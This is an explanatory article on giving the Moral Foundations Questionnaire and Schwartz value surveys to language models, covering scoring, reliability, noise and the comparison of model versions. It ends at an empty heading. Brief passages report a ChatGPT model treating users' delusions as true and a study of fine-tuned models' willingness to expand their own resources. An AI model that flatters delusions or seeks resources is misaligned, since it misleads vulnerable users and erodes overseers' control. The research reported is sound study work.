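# Moral foundations and Schwartz value profiles across generations of language models

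## What do the Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Schwartz's value surveys measure?

Moral Foundations Theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues have developed since 2004, describes the concerns that people bring to judgements of right and wrong. The theory of basic human values, which the psychologist Shalom Schwartz set out in 1992, describes the goals that people treat as guiding principles in their lives. Psychologists have used questionnaires based on both theories in dozens of countries. Researchers now give the same questionnaires to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Companies replace these models often, so researchers can also use the answers to check whether the values a model expresses change from one version to the next. Interpreting the scores requires knowing what the questions are, how psychologists turn answers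 into scores, and what the scores have correlated with in people.

### Moral Foundations Theory

Moral codes differ a great deal between cultures, yet certain themes keep coming back. Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023), in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, give an example from India. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic.) Among Brahmins, a son who eats meat or cuts his hair in the ten days after his father's death does something immoral, while Western cultures find both perfectly acceptable. Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed in 2004 that people everywhere have access to the same few kinds of moral intuition, meaning quick reactions that come before any reasoning, and that cultures build different moralities by giving them different weight. They named five:

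- **Care:** concern about emotional and physical harm to others.
- **Fairness:** concern about cheating, unequal treatment and the denial of rights.
- **Loyalty:** concern about standing by one's own group, especially against outsiders.
- **Authority:** concern about deference to legitimate authorities and the defence of traditions.
- **Purity:** concern about bodily or spiritual contamination. Some instruments call it sanctity.

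Care and fairness are called the individualizing foundations because they protect individuals from harm and unfair treatment. Loyalty, authority and purity are called the binding foundations because they hold groups and institutions together.

Haidt and his colleagues never insisted that there are exactly five foundations. They count a concern as a foundation if it is common in people's judgements of third parties, sets off automatic emotional reactions, appears widely across cultures, shows signs of innate preparation and fits an existing evolutionary model. Some researchers have since added liberty, a concern about people who dominate or constrain others. Atari and colleagues split fairness into equality, the intuition that people should get equal treatment and equal outcomes, and proportionality, the intuition that people should get what their effort or merit has earned. A person can want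 hard work to be rewarded and still want less inequality, so the two are not opposite ends of one scale.

### Three instruments for the foundations

Jesse Graham, Haidt and Brian Nosek wrote the standard instrument, the *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (2008), or MFQ-30. In the first half, respondents rate how relevant various considerations are when they decide whether something is right or wrong, from 0 (not at all relevant) to 5 (extremely relevant). One authority item is "Whether or not someone showed a lack of respect for authority". In the second half, they rate their agreement with statements from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One purity item is "People should not do things that are disgusting, even if no one is harmed". Each foundation has three items in each half, and the six ratings add up to a score between 0 and 30. Two more items, about whether being good at math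 bears on right and wrong and whether doing good is better than doing bad, are used only to identify people who are not paying attention.

Researchers do not all use this scoring, so results from different papers can be confusing to compare. Andersen and Dichas (2026), in *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, use a sample of 1,282 Norwegians who averaged 26.7 on care, while the American scoring sheet gives an average of 20.2 for political moderates in the United States. Most of the difference comes from coding the Norwegian answers from 1 to 6 instead of 0 to 5, which adds one point per item and six per foundation. On the American coding, the Norwegians score 20.7. Other researchers report the average rating per item instead of the sum, or merge foundations. *Moral values, social ideologies and threat-based cognition* averages care and fairness into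 one individualizing score and the other three foundations into one binding score. The original form does not measure liberty, so researchers who want to include it must add their own items. The version in *Political orientation, moral foundations, and COVID-19 social distancing* has nine liberty items, six about economic liberty and three about freedom of lifestyle.

Atari and colleagues published a successor, the MFQ-2, in 2023. They started with 116 candidate items and cut them to 36 through rounds of testing that covered 25 populations, leaving six each for care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Respondents rate how well each statement describes them, from 1 (does not describe me at all) to 5 (describes me extremely well), and the score for a foundation is the average of its six items. One loyalty item is "I think children should be taught to be loyal to their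 country". They dropped the relevance format because it had made the scales less consistent and confused some researchers. They also deliberately included many items about feelings, such as "It pains me when I see someone ignoring the needs of another human being", because the theory treats moral judgement as intuitive. A language model may give that item a low rating because it has learned to deny having feelings, rather than because it ranks care low.

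The MFQ-2 replaces fairness with equality and proportionality, which complicates comparisons between an older model tested on the MFQ-30 and a newer one tested on the MFQ-2. Fairness items in the MFQ-30 mention rights, justice and being treated differently from others, and only one of the six concerns money. Every equality item in the MFQ-2 concerns the division of money, resources or rewards, and most favour roughly equal shares for all. A model could therefore score near the top on fairness and near the middle on equality without any change in its answers to comparable questions.

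In the Moral Foundations Vignettes, from 2015, respondents judge short scenes instead of describing themselves or agreeing with principles. They rate how wrong the behaviour in each scene is, from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). Each scene breaks one foundation, except for some that break only a social convention and serve as a comparison. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave 116 of the scenes to models. A fairness scene reads "You see a student copying a classmate's answer sheet on a makeup final exam". The set also covers liberty, for example with a man who tells his fiancée that she must switch to his political party. Kirgis scores a model by subtracting the average rating of a nationally representative sample of Americans from the model's rating of each scene, then averaging the differences within each foundation. A sample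 of people used for comparison in this way is called a human baseline. A score of −0.5 on loyalty means that the model rates disloyal acts half a point less severely than Americans do on average, not that it rates loyalty below the other foundations.

### Liberals and conservatives

Much of the theory's fame comes from its application to American politics. In *When Morality Opposes Justice*, Haidt and Graham (2007) proposed, as a first approximation, that liberals value virtues based on care and fairness, while conservatives value virtues based on all five foundations. Graham, Haidt and Nosek tested this in four studies, using several methods, in *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations* (2009). Liberals consistently endorsed and used care and fairness more than loyalty, authority and purity, while conservatives endorsed and used the five more evenly. Later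 work has repeated the result, which also holds when fairness is split into equality and proportionality. *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community* describes progressives as stressing care and especially equality, conservatives as weighing all six foundations, and proportionality as a concern that bridges the two groups.

This is why researchers so often call a model's profile (its set of scores on all the foundations of an instrument) liberal. But ordinary respondents also score higher on the individualizing foundations, care and fairness, than on the other three. Politically moderate Americans average 20.2 on care and 20.5 on fairness, against 16.0 on loyalty, 16.5 on authority and 12.6 on purity, and the Norwegian sample shows the same pattern. American liberals differ in the size of the gap between the two groups of foundations, so calling a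 model's profile liberal would require comparing its gap with theirs.

### The dispute over five factors

In people, MFQ-30 scores correlate with other measures in the ways one would expect. According to Atari and colleagues, care correlates with empathy, fairness with support for social justice, loyalty with worry about national security, authority with respect for tradition, and purity with religious attendance and sensitivity to disgust. Whether the questionnaire measures five separate things, and the same five everywhere, is much less settled.

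Researchers usually test for the five foundations with factor analysis, a statistical method that finds which items people tend to answer alike. If there are five foundations, the thirty items should form five clusters. Comparing average scores between countries also requires measurement invariance, which means that the same items belong to the same clusters in each country, that they are tied to those clusters about as strongly in each, and that people with the same underlying concern give about the same rating. Without it, a difference in average scores may only reflect how people in two places read or use the items.

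Graham and colleagues found in 2011 that a five-factor model fitted answers to the English version better than models with one or two factors, and several teams in other countries found the same. But all these models fitted poorly by the usual standards. *Remapping the foundations of morality* confirms the poor fit of the existing models and offers a different one. Atari and colleagues report that when researchers gave a 20-item short form in 27 countries, the answers lacked the invariance needed to compare them across countries. In a comparison between Iran and the United States, all three conditions for invariance failed. American answers formed two separate clusters, one of care and fairness and one of the binding foundations, whereas Iranian answers formed a single dense network. A British study suggested that two factors, compassion and traditionalism, might be enough.

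Doğruyol and colleagues (2019), in *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory is stable...*, tested a short form of the questionnaire in 30 societies and found support for at least five kinds of moral concern. Atari and colleagues object that the study sorts all societies into only two groups, WEIRD and non-WEIRD. The two sides disagree less than this suggests, because Doğruyol and colleagues also found that how strongly items relate to factors differs between the two groups, which alone makes comparing average scores across cultures doubtful. The MFQ-2 is meant to fix such problems, and its scales are more consistent. PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* gives reliability coefficients between .73 and .95 across 19 nations (1 would be perfect), while scales of the older form often fall below the conventional minimum of .70.

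The questionnaires may not measure the same things in language models as in people, because a structure found in people's answers need not exist in a model's. Kirgis examined how foundation scores correlated across models from different companies. Loyalty, authority and purity were positively correlated, as the theory predicts. Care and fairness were not strongly correlated, and care correlated with purity and authority instead. Kirgis suspects that all companies train their models hard against harmful output, whatever other values they favour. If so, a model's high care score may partly reflect a safety policy.

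### Schwartz's circle of values

Schwartz is mainly concerned with values rather than judgements of wrongdoing. *Basic Human Values* defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. Schwartz derives ten values from three needs that every society has to meet: people's biological needs, the need to coordinate with others, and the need of groups to survive. The table lists the values in the order of the circle, with an example of each from the portraits that respondents read.

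| Value | Higher-order group | Goal | A person who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | Openness to change | Independent thought and action | likes to think up new ideas |
| Stimulation | Openness to change | Excitement, novelty and challenge | looks for adventures and takes risks |
| Hedonism | Between openness and self-enhancement | Pleasure for oneself | wants to have a good time |
| Achievement | Self-enhancement | Success by social standards | hopes others will recognise achievements |
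| Power | Self-enhancement | Control over people and resources | wants to be rich and to be obeyed |
| Security | Conservation | Safety and stability | avoids anything dangerous |
| Conformity | Conservation | Restraint of impulses that break norms | follows rules even when nobody is watching |
| Tradition | Conservation | Respect for inherited customs | keeps the customs of family or religion |
| Benevolence | Self-transcendence | Welfare of people close to oneself | helps those nearby and is loyal to friends |
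| Universalism | Self-transcendence | Welfare of all people and of nature | wants equal treatment for everyone |

Universalism sits next to self-direction, which completes the circle. Neighbouring values are compatible, in that one action can often serve both. For example, someone who seeks success for its own sake usually gains standing over others too. Values on opposite sides conflict. Pursuing power, for example, tends to get in the way of protecting everyone's welfare. The four higher-order groups are the ends of two axes. Self-transcendence (concern for others) is opposite self-enhancement (concern for one's own interests and rank), and openness to change is opposite conservation (order, self-restriction and resistance to change). Schwartz reports evidence for this arrangement from samples in 67 nations.

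The circular order of the values can be tested. If an attitude correlates most strongly with one value, the correlation should weaken step by step in both directions around the circle and be weakest, or negative, on the far side. In Schwartz's example, the 2001 Italian election, support for the centre-right was highest among people who stressed security and power and lowest among those who stressed universalism, with the other values mostly in between. The boundaries between values are a matter of convenience, because the circle is continuous. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) also gives a refined version with 19 values. It divides universalism, for example, into tolerance, concern for equality and justice, and care for nature, and adds humility and "face", the wish to protect one's public image.

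Researchers measure the values with two kinds of questionnaire. The older Schwartz Value Survey (SVS) lists 56 or 57 abstract terms, each with a short gloss, such as "EQUALITY (equal opportunity for all)" for universalism. Respondents first pick out the terms that matter most and least to them, then rate each term as a guiding principle in their lives, from −1 (opposed to my values) through 0 (not important) to 7 (of supreme importance). The Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) replaces the abstract terms with short descriptions of people, such as "It is important to him to be rich". Respondents say how much each person is like them, choosing from six options that range from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". The PVQ has versions with 21, 40 and 57 portraits, and the longest, the PVQ-RR, covers the 19 refined values.

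A single answer affects a value's score more on a shorter form. In the 21-item form, which the European Social Survey has used since 2002, universalism has three items and every other value has two, so changing one answer by one point moves the score of any value except universalism by half a point. The longer PVQ-RR is also more consistent, with an average reliability of .77 for the ten values, against .57 for the short form. GESIS, a German institute that documents survey scales, notes that the European form numbers its options from 1 for "very much like me" to 6 for "not like me at all", so a researcher who forgets to reverse the numbers will reverse the profile. The portraits have also long come in male and female versions, neither of which obviously suits a chatbot. Sommer, Dorer and colleagues (2025) have revised the 21-item form with gender-neutral wording in *Revision and Cross-cultural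 Adaptation of the Human Values Scale for Self-completion Modes*.

People typically rank Schwartz's values in a certain order, as they do the moral foundations, so a model that gives the same order is not remarkable. In the 2012 European survey of 54,673 people in 29 countries, the portrait of someone who wants everyone treated equally averaged 4.97 and the portrait of someone who wants to be rich averaged 3.10, on a scale where 6 is "very much like me".

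### Centring

Two respondents can rank their values in the same order even if one rates nearly everything as important and the other rarely goes above the middle of the scale. Schwartz therefore recommends centring the scores by subtracting each respondent's average rating across all items from their score for each value. The centred score shows how important a value is to the respondent relative to their other values.

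Suppose a model rates universalism 6 and power 2, and its average over all items is 4.5. Subtracting the average gives centred scores of +1.5 for universalism and −2.5 for power. A second model answers every item one point lower, so it rates universalism 5 and power 1, and its average is 3.5. Its centred scores are still +1.5 and −2.5, so the two models have the same profile, even though the second model's raw scores suggest that it cares less about everything.

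Researchers centre scores partly for statistical reasons and partly because of a claim about behaviour. Borg and Bardi quote Schwartz's argument that trade-offs between values influence behaviour, so surveys should measure relative importance. Schwartz's evidence includes a game in which 90 students divided money between themselves and an unknown member of their group. Among students who rated benevolence high and power low, 87% made the cooperative choice. The rate was between 35% and 43% for every other combination, so a high rating for benevolence made little difference unless the rating for power was low.

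Centred scores can be misleading when one compares versions of a model. Suppose a newer version of the first model still rates universalism 6 and power 2 but rates the other eight values higher, so that its average rises from 4.5 to 5. Its centred score for universalism drops from +1.5 to +1 and for power from −2.5 to −3, although its answers to those items haven't changed. A centred score can thus fall only because other ratings rose, and one needs the raw ratings to tell whether this happened. GESIS publishes both raw and centred reference figures, since some analyses, such as factor analysis, require raw scores.

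Researchers who use the moral foundations instruments often report raw scores, so a general tendency to agree raises the score on every foundation. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) centre each respondent's MFQ-2 ratings by subtracting that respondent's average, then also divide by how widely the ratings spread. A model that answers with 1s and 5s therefore gets the same scores as one that answers with 2s and 4s in the same pattern. These scores are not comparable with raw MFQ-2 averages or with the differences from human ratings that Kirgis reports.

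### Where the two theories overlap

Some concepts in the two theories clearly resemble each other. Care is close to benevolence, because both concern the welfare of others. Authority has much in common with conformity and tradition, since the authority items of the MFQ-2 mention obedience to parents, learning from one's elders and cherishing traditional values. Fairness, particularly equality, resembles universalism. Given these similarities, researchers might hope to infer a model's Schwartz profile from its moral foundations, or to combine an MFQ study of one generation with a PVQ study of the next.

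A score on one questionnaire cannot stand in for a score on the other, partly because the scales differ but mainly because the concepts do. Benevolence concerns people with whom one is in regular contact, and one of its two items in the 21-item form is about loyalty to friends, so it partly overlaps with the loyalty foundation. Care extends to strangers and, in the MFQ-30, to defenceless animals, so it overlaps with universalism. The authority foundation concerns deference to those in charge, which is nearly the reverse of Schwartz's power value, the wish to be in charge. Achievement, stimulation and hedonism have no counterpart among the foundations, and purity has none among the ten values. A centred Schwartz score also depends on all the other values in the survey, including those that the MFQ leaves out. Even where two scales are correlated in people, a model's answers to the two questionnaires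 may not be linked in the same way.

### Giving a questionnaire to a language model

Researchers give a model a questionnaire by sending it text and recording its reply. Haslett and colleagues sent a standing instruction to respond only with a number from 1 to 5, followed by the meaning of the five numbers and a single statement from the MFQ-2. Models choose their words partly at random, so the team gave each model the survey 20 times under each condition and averaged the answers. Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?*, sent all 57 portraits of the PVQ-RR at once, which lets a model's earlier answers influence its later ones, much as a person might try to stay consistent. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect, don't need repeated surveys because researchers can read the probability of each answer directly. Andersen and Dichas recorded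 the probability that the model assigned to each digit from 1 to 6 as its next piece of text and took the weighted average. If "4" has probability 0.7 and "5" has 0.3, the item scores 4.3. These methods don't ensure that a model responds to the content of the items, and three of the six models Andersen and Dichas tested failed the attention check.

A generation is a released version of a model family, considered in relation to the versions before and after it. Haslett and colleagues tested twenty models, including OpenAI's successive versions GPT-4 (2023), GPT-4o (2024) and GPT-4.1 (2025). But they were studying whether Chinese and American models differ, so their design treats these versions as separate models. Generations also usually differ in more than their place in the sequence. Andersen and Dichas tested two generations of Qwen, a family from the Chinese company Alibaba, but the older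 model has 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and the newer ones have 8 and 14 billion, so size may explain any difference between their profiles.

Training has two broad parts. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of writing. Post-training then turns it into an assistant, usually through supervised fine-tuning, where it learns to imitate example answers, and preference optimization, where it learns to favour answers like those that human raters or other models preferred. A company can change either part between versions, or keep the pretrained model and redo only the post-training. Kirgis found that models from the same company tend to have similar profiles. This is consistent with an effect of post-training, but Kirgis could not separate that from the effect of the text the models had learned from.

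## How can a real change between two model versions be told from noise?

A new version of a model can score lower on loyalty than the previous one for reasons other than the change of version. The answers may have varied by chance, the researcher may have worded the instructions differently or picked other items, or the company may have altered one of the models without changing its name. Before attributing a difference to the new version, researchers have to estimate how much these other causes would change the score between two tests of the same model.

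### Random sampling and prompt wording

A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words. Hosted models' answers to identical questions vary even at temperature 0, where the model always takes the most probable option. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) explains that a server processes many users' requests together, that the other requests slightly affect the calculation, and that successive requests may reach different hardware. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites a test by the company Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 runs of a large open-weight model at temperature 0 produced 80 different replies.

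Lowering the temperature can also change the quantity being measured. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) gives the example of a true/false test on which a model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly between one third and one, depending on the question. At ordinary temperature the model averages two thirds. At temperature 0, probabilities above one half become one and those below become zero, which raises the average to three quarters. Averaging over repeated runs is a better way to reduce noise, though each added run helps less. In another of Miller's examples, asking each question twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third and asking four times cuts it by half, but no number of repetitions can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from differences between the questions.

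Repeated runs also share whatever is peculiar to the instructions. As *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) points out, agreement between runs under one prompt supports conclusions about that prompt and that model only. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, breaks the variance of an average score into parts. Leaving out the interactions between them, for N items, V wordings of the prompt and R runs it is

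variance = (item variance ÷ N) + (wording variance ÷ V) + (run variance ÷ (N × V × R)).

Adding more items or runs does not reduce the middle term, so a study with a single wording keeps that error however much data it collects. The size of the error depends on the task. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, Messing found that four wordings gave accuracies between 83.9% and 85.3%, a negligible difference.

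Moral questions can be much more sensitive. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, put 20 dilemmas to ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, varying whether the question was about approving or opposing an action, the order of the options and their labels. With reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaned heavily towards the word "no" and towards the last option listed. Its yes-no bias was −0.91, where −1 means always answering "no", both to "do you approve?" and to "do you oppose?". Its successor, Claude Sonnet 5, scored +0.07 and +0.12 in two configurations. A researcher who asked both versions only whether they approve of an action could easily mistake this difference for a change in moral outlook. Ratings on graded scales were much more stable, with equivalent wordings typically moving a model's position by about 0.14 on a scale from −1 to 1. This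 is encouraging for the moral foundations and Schwartz questionnaires, which use graded scales.

### The choice of items

Miller recommends treating the items of a questionnaire as a random sample from a much larger pool of items it could have included. This makes it possible to calculate how much a result depends on the particular items used.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two versions of a model each rate the same 16 loyalty scenes several times, and that the newer version's ratings average 0.30 lower. The drop is not the same for every scene, and the 16 differences have a standard deviation of 0.8. The standard error of the average drop, which measures how much it would vary from one set of 16 scenes to another, is

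0.8 ÷ √16 = 0.2.

The 95% confidence interval for the drop extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from −0.09 to 0.69. Because the interval includes zero, the drop may only reflect the choice of scenes, and a different 16 scenes might have shown no drop.

This calculation is paired, meaning it uses the difference between the two versions' ratings of each scene. Pairing removes the variation that comes from any version rating some scenes as worse than others. If each version's ratings have a standard deviation of 1.0, an unpaired comparison of the two averages has a standard error of 0.35 instead of 0.2. A paired comparison requires both versions to have answered the same items.

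The interval applies to loyalty in general. A researcher who only wants to know whether the new version judges these 16 scenes more leniently can ignore the choice of scenes and needs only enough repeated runs. Counting repeated answers as new items makes the interval too narrow. Twenty runs of 16 scenes produce 320 pairs of ratings, and dividing 0.8 by √320 gives a standard error of 0.045, which would make a drop of 0.30 look far too large to be noise. Didenko and colleagues put 225 scenarios to most of their models 30 times each, and calculate that treating every run as independent would have understated their standard errors by a factor of about 5.5.

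Short questionnaires make the problem worse. The 21-item PVQ has two or three items per value. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) says this is too few to estimate variance reliably, so it uses the 40-item form to study how consistently models answer related items.

### Unannounced changes behind an unchanged name

Researchers usually request a commercial model by name through an API, an interface for automated requests, and the same name can lead to a different model a few weeks later. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested how ChatGPT responds to a user who is sliding into delusion or conspiracy theories. They compared their October 2025 results with August results from the benchmark SpiralBench, which used the same 14 opening messages and the same API name, gpt-5-chat-latest. In August the model showed about ten times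 as much harmful behaviour, such as treating a delusion as true, as helpful behaviour, such as pushing back. By October the ratio had roughly reversed. GPT-4o gave roughly the same results both times, which makes it less likely that a difference in procedure caused the reversal.

To look for such changes, Chauvin and colleagues sent the letter "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 API endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve models. They recorded the probabilities of the possible first pieces of the reply. These always fluctuate a little, so the team looked for lasting shifts in their averages. At the provider Fireworks they found nine likely changes across 14 endpoints, or 2.2 per endpoint per year. At Chutes the rate was 0.8. The method can detect a single step of extra training, and it also reacts to new hardware or software, so many of these changes may be too small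 to affect a value profile. Larger changes also occur. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) lists three incidents in 2025 in which the chatbot Grok ran on altered standing instructions on X, and a set of bugs at Anthropic that affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak and went unnoticed for weeks.

How a model is accessed also affects its behaviour. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as on the ChatGPT website. If an older version is tested on a website and a newer one through an API, their results could differ for that reason alone.

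### What a comparison of generations needs

Using the same prompts for both versions cancels any wording effect that they share. Effects that differ between them remain, such as the pull towards "no" in Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a careful study averages over several wordings. In the loyalty example, if a change of wording typically shifts the gap between the versions by 0.15, the standard error rises from 0.20 to 0.25 with one wording, but only to 0.22 with three. A study also needs repeated runs to measure how much a version's answers vary from run to run.

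Researchers also have to retest the old version. Suppose a model averaged 3.2 on loyalty in 2024 and its successor averages 2.9 in 2026. If the old model still averages 3.2 when tested on the same day and under the same conditions as the new one, the drop probably comes from the new version. If it now averages 2.9, something else has changed, perhaps the instructions or the model offered under the old name. Researchers who copy the old figure from an earlier paper can't tell these two cases apart. Retesting is easiest with open-weight models, because researchers can keep a copy. Companies can withdraw commercial models, and then nobody outside the company can repeat the test.

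Many newer models reason at length before answering and older ones did not, which makes generations harder to compare. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained copies of a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on medical advice and then asked whether they would turn down chances to expand their own resources. When both reasoned first, a copy whose training advice was three-quarters harmful gave the desired answer only 1.2 percentage points less often than a copy trained on correct advice. With reasoning switched off, the gap was 30.4 points. A comparison of generations should therefore hold the reasoning setting constant where possible, and otherwise report the setting used for each model.

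### How consistently models rate the moral foundations vignettes

Test-retest reliability is the degree to which a respondent's answers agree when the same test is given again. In *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, Oliver, Crawley and colleagues (2026) used 90 of the Moral Foundations Vignettes to estimate it for six chat models: GPT-4, Claude 3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 3, DeepSeek V-3 and a Mistral model. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and Grok 3 from early 2025, but no two of the six belong to the same family, so the study does not compare successive versions of any model.

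The team shuffled the scenes into five orders and entered each order by hand into every model's public chat window, all within five hours. For each scene, the model gave the usual wrongness rating from 0 to 4 and a one-sentence reason. Each model produced 450 ratings, for a total of 2,700, although the paper in one place gives 2,700 as the number per model.

On average, the models rated fairness violations most severely, at 2.86, and loyalty violations least severely, at 1.50. (The paper's discussion section lists liberty as the lowest, which contradicts its results.) Claude averaged 1.19 on loyalty, GPT-4 1.30 and Gemini 1.42. All six models rated care and fairness violations as worse than violations of the binding foundations, by margins ranging from 0.53 points for Grok 3 to 0.93 for Claude. They differed more over purity, where DeepSeek averaged 2.92 and Gemini 2.36. At the end of each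 block, the researchers asked the models to describe themselves. Of the 30 answers about religion, 24 amounted to secular humanism, and 21 of the 30 about politics were progressive.

Oliver and colleagues measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from lasting differences between scenes rather than changes from block to block. A value of 1 means that a model repeats the same pattern of ratings in every block, and 0 means that its ratings in one block don't help predict those in the next. The table shows each model's intraclass correlation beside its mean rating over all scenes.

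| Model | Mean rating | All scenes | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity | Liberty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.29 | .767 | .677 | .695 | .463 | .399 | .843 | .500 |
| Claude 3 | 2.26 | .760 | .662 | .811 | .566 | .549 | .814 | .585 |
| Grok 3 | 2.26 | .758 | .771 | .770 | .561 | .378 | .904 | .438 |
| DeepSeek V-3 | 2.69 | .731 | .657 | .835 | .375 | .579 | .879 | .737 |
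| Mistral | 2.27 | .689 | .650 | .759 | .335 | .541 | .900 | .286 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.10 | .505 | .417 | .677 | .049 | .218 | .598 | .170 |

Purity is the most reliable foundation for every model except Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose ratings were more reliable on fairness (.677) than on purity (.598). Loyalty and authority are much less reliable. Gemini's reliability on loyalty was .049, so its rating of a loyalty scene in one block barely predicted its rating of that scene in the next. Averaging the five blocks raises GPT-4's overall reliability from .77 to .94, but raises Gemini's reliability on loyalty only from .05 to .21. Gemini would need about 78 blocks to reach .80 on loyalty, by the standard formula.

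A model's average for loyalty can be stable even when this correlation is low. Claude's most common loyalty rating was 1 and its average was 1.19, so its ratings were probably close together, with few lasting differences between scenes to detect. Grok 3's most common purity rating was 4 and its average was 2.58, which implies a wide spread and makes a high correlation easier to reach. The team's chosen form of correlation also ignores shifts that raise or lower a whole block. Anyone judging a change between generations would want to know how far apart the five block averages for loyalty are.

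The study's conditions also made consistent answers more likely. The team told the models in the opening prompt that their answers should reflect consistent patterns of moral reasoning, never varied the wording, and ran the tests over five hours, which is too short to catch most unannounced model changes. The team reports a temperature of 0, though public chat sites do not normally offer that setting.

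### Two ways to set a no-change reference

A no-change reference is an estimate of how much a test's results would differ if the model had stayed the same. Kaplan measured this directly with a null test, in which each of 40 model configurations answered the same questions twice. On the self-interest questions, increases and decreases nearly cancelled out, so the average difference was 0.6 percentage points, but a typical single difference was about 3 points. Results for an unmodified model also varied by up to about 3 points between servers.

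Kaplan then calculates the smallest change that a test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. In the invented loyalty example, that is 0.56 points, so a study with 16 scenes would usually miss a true drop of 0.30, and detecting it 80% of the time would take about 56 scenes. When a test finds no significant change, Kaplan also reports how large a change could still be present. In the loyalty example, Kaplan's 90% interval includes drops as large as 0.63 points, so a considerable drop would still be possible.

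Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Moving Target*, instead used simulation to estimate how much scores would change by chance. They tested three successive generations of each of four open model families (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma) on five benchmarks of truthfulness, fairness and safety. Scores changed by an average of 8.0 percentage points between adjacent generations, counting rises and falls alike. Chance alone would produce some average change, because rises and falls don't cancel out when direction is ignored. To measure this, they simulated the scores 5,000 times, giving all generations of a family the same underlying success rate on each benchmark and prompt, and got an average change of 2.2 points.

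The observed drift is 3.6 times this reference, which is strong evidence that scores do not carry over from one generation to the next. Fan and colleagues caution that the simulation treats results as independent even though the generations answered the same items and the prompts shared a model, so the true noise could be larger or smaller. Some of the models also grew between generations. Neither Fan and colleagues nor Kaplan used the moral foundations or Schwartz questionnaires, so their figures cannot serve as thresholds for a change in loyalty or universalism scores, but their methods would transfer easily.

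### Measures for comparing two profiles

Four measures recur in comparisons of value profiles:

- **Difference of means:** the new version's average score on a foundation or value minus the old version's.
- **Cosine similarity of standardized answers:** a measure of whether two profiles have the same shape. Standardizing means centring each version's answers and dividing them by their spread. The result runs from 1 (same shape) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (opposite shape).
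- **Euclidean distance:** the square root of the sum of the squared differences between two profiles. It is 0 for identical profiles and has no fixed maximum.
- **Rank correlation:** the agreement between two orderings, from 1 (same order) to −1 (reverse order).

They can disagree sharply. For example, suppose a hypothetical old version scores 4.5 on care, 4.3 on fairness, 3.0 on loyalty, 2.8 on authority and 2.4 on purity, and has three possible successors.

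| Change in the new version | Difference on loyalty | Cosine similarity | Euclidean distance | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every score falls by 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.00 | 1.12 | 1.0 |
| Loyalty and authority swap scores | −0.2 | .99 | 0.28 | 0.9 |
| Every score moves halfway to the profile's average | +0.2 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.0 |

The gap between the individualizing and binding foundations is half as large in the last successor as in the old model, but cosine similarity and rank correlation show no change. Euclidean distance shows the change but not its direction. It also cannot be negative, so noise always pushes it above zero. If five scores each differ by 0.1 between two tests of the same model, the distance is 0.22.

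*Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* applies a distance of this general kind to model updates.

A 2024 experiment measured how far models' moral judgements were from people's. Among Llama models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the distance fell from 1.1 to 0.8 between Llama 2 and Llama 3, then rose to 1.6 with Llama 3.1. A model's profile can also change while this distance stays the same, because two versions can be equally far from people in different directions.

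Rank correlation is the least informative of the four measures, but it may be the least affected by differences in procedure. Didenko and colleagues ranked 20 models by how often they chose one side in scenarios about cultural values, and repeated the test for 11 of them in Russian and at a second temperature. The models' order stayed broadly the same across languages, temperatures, topics and roles, even where their scores shifted by more than 20% of the scale. When two studies used different prompts, comparing rank orders is therefore safer than comparing raw scores.

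## Have care and fairness stayed the highest-rated foundations?

Care and fairness could have stayed on top in three senses: they still rank first and second, their scores have not changed, or their lead over the other foundations has not changed. If a new version of a model rates every foundation half a point lower, the scores change but the ranking and the lead do not. If only loyalty rises by half a point, the care and fairness scores stay the same but their lead over loyalty shrinks. In GPT and Claude models up to 2024, care and fairness rank first and second consistently when a model has to choose between foundations, and less consistently when it judges them one at a time. Their scores have clearly changed. Their lead has changed less, though researchers have tracked it through only a few versions.

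### GPT-3 and PaLM

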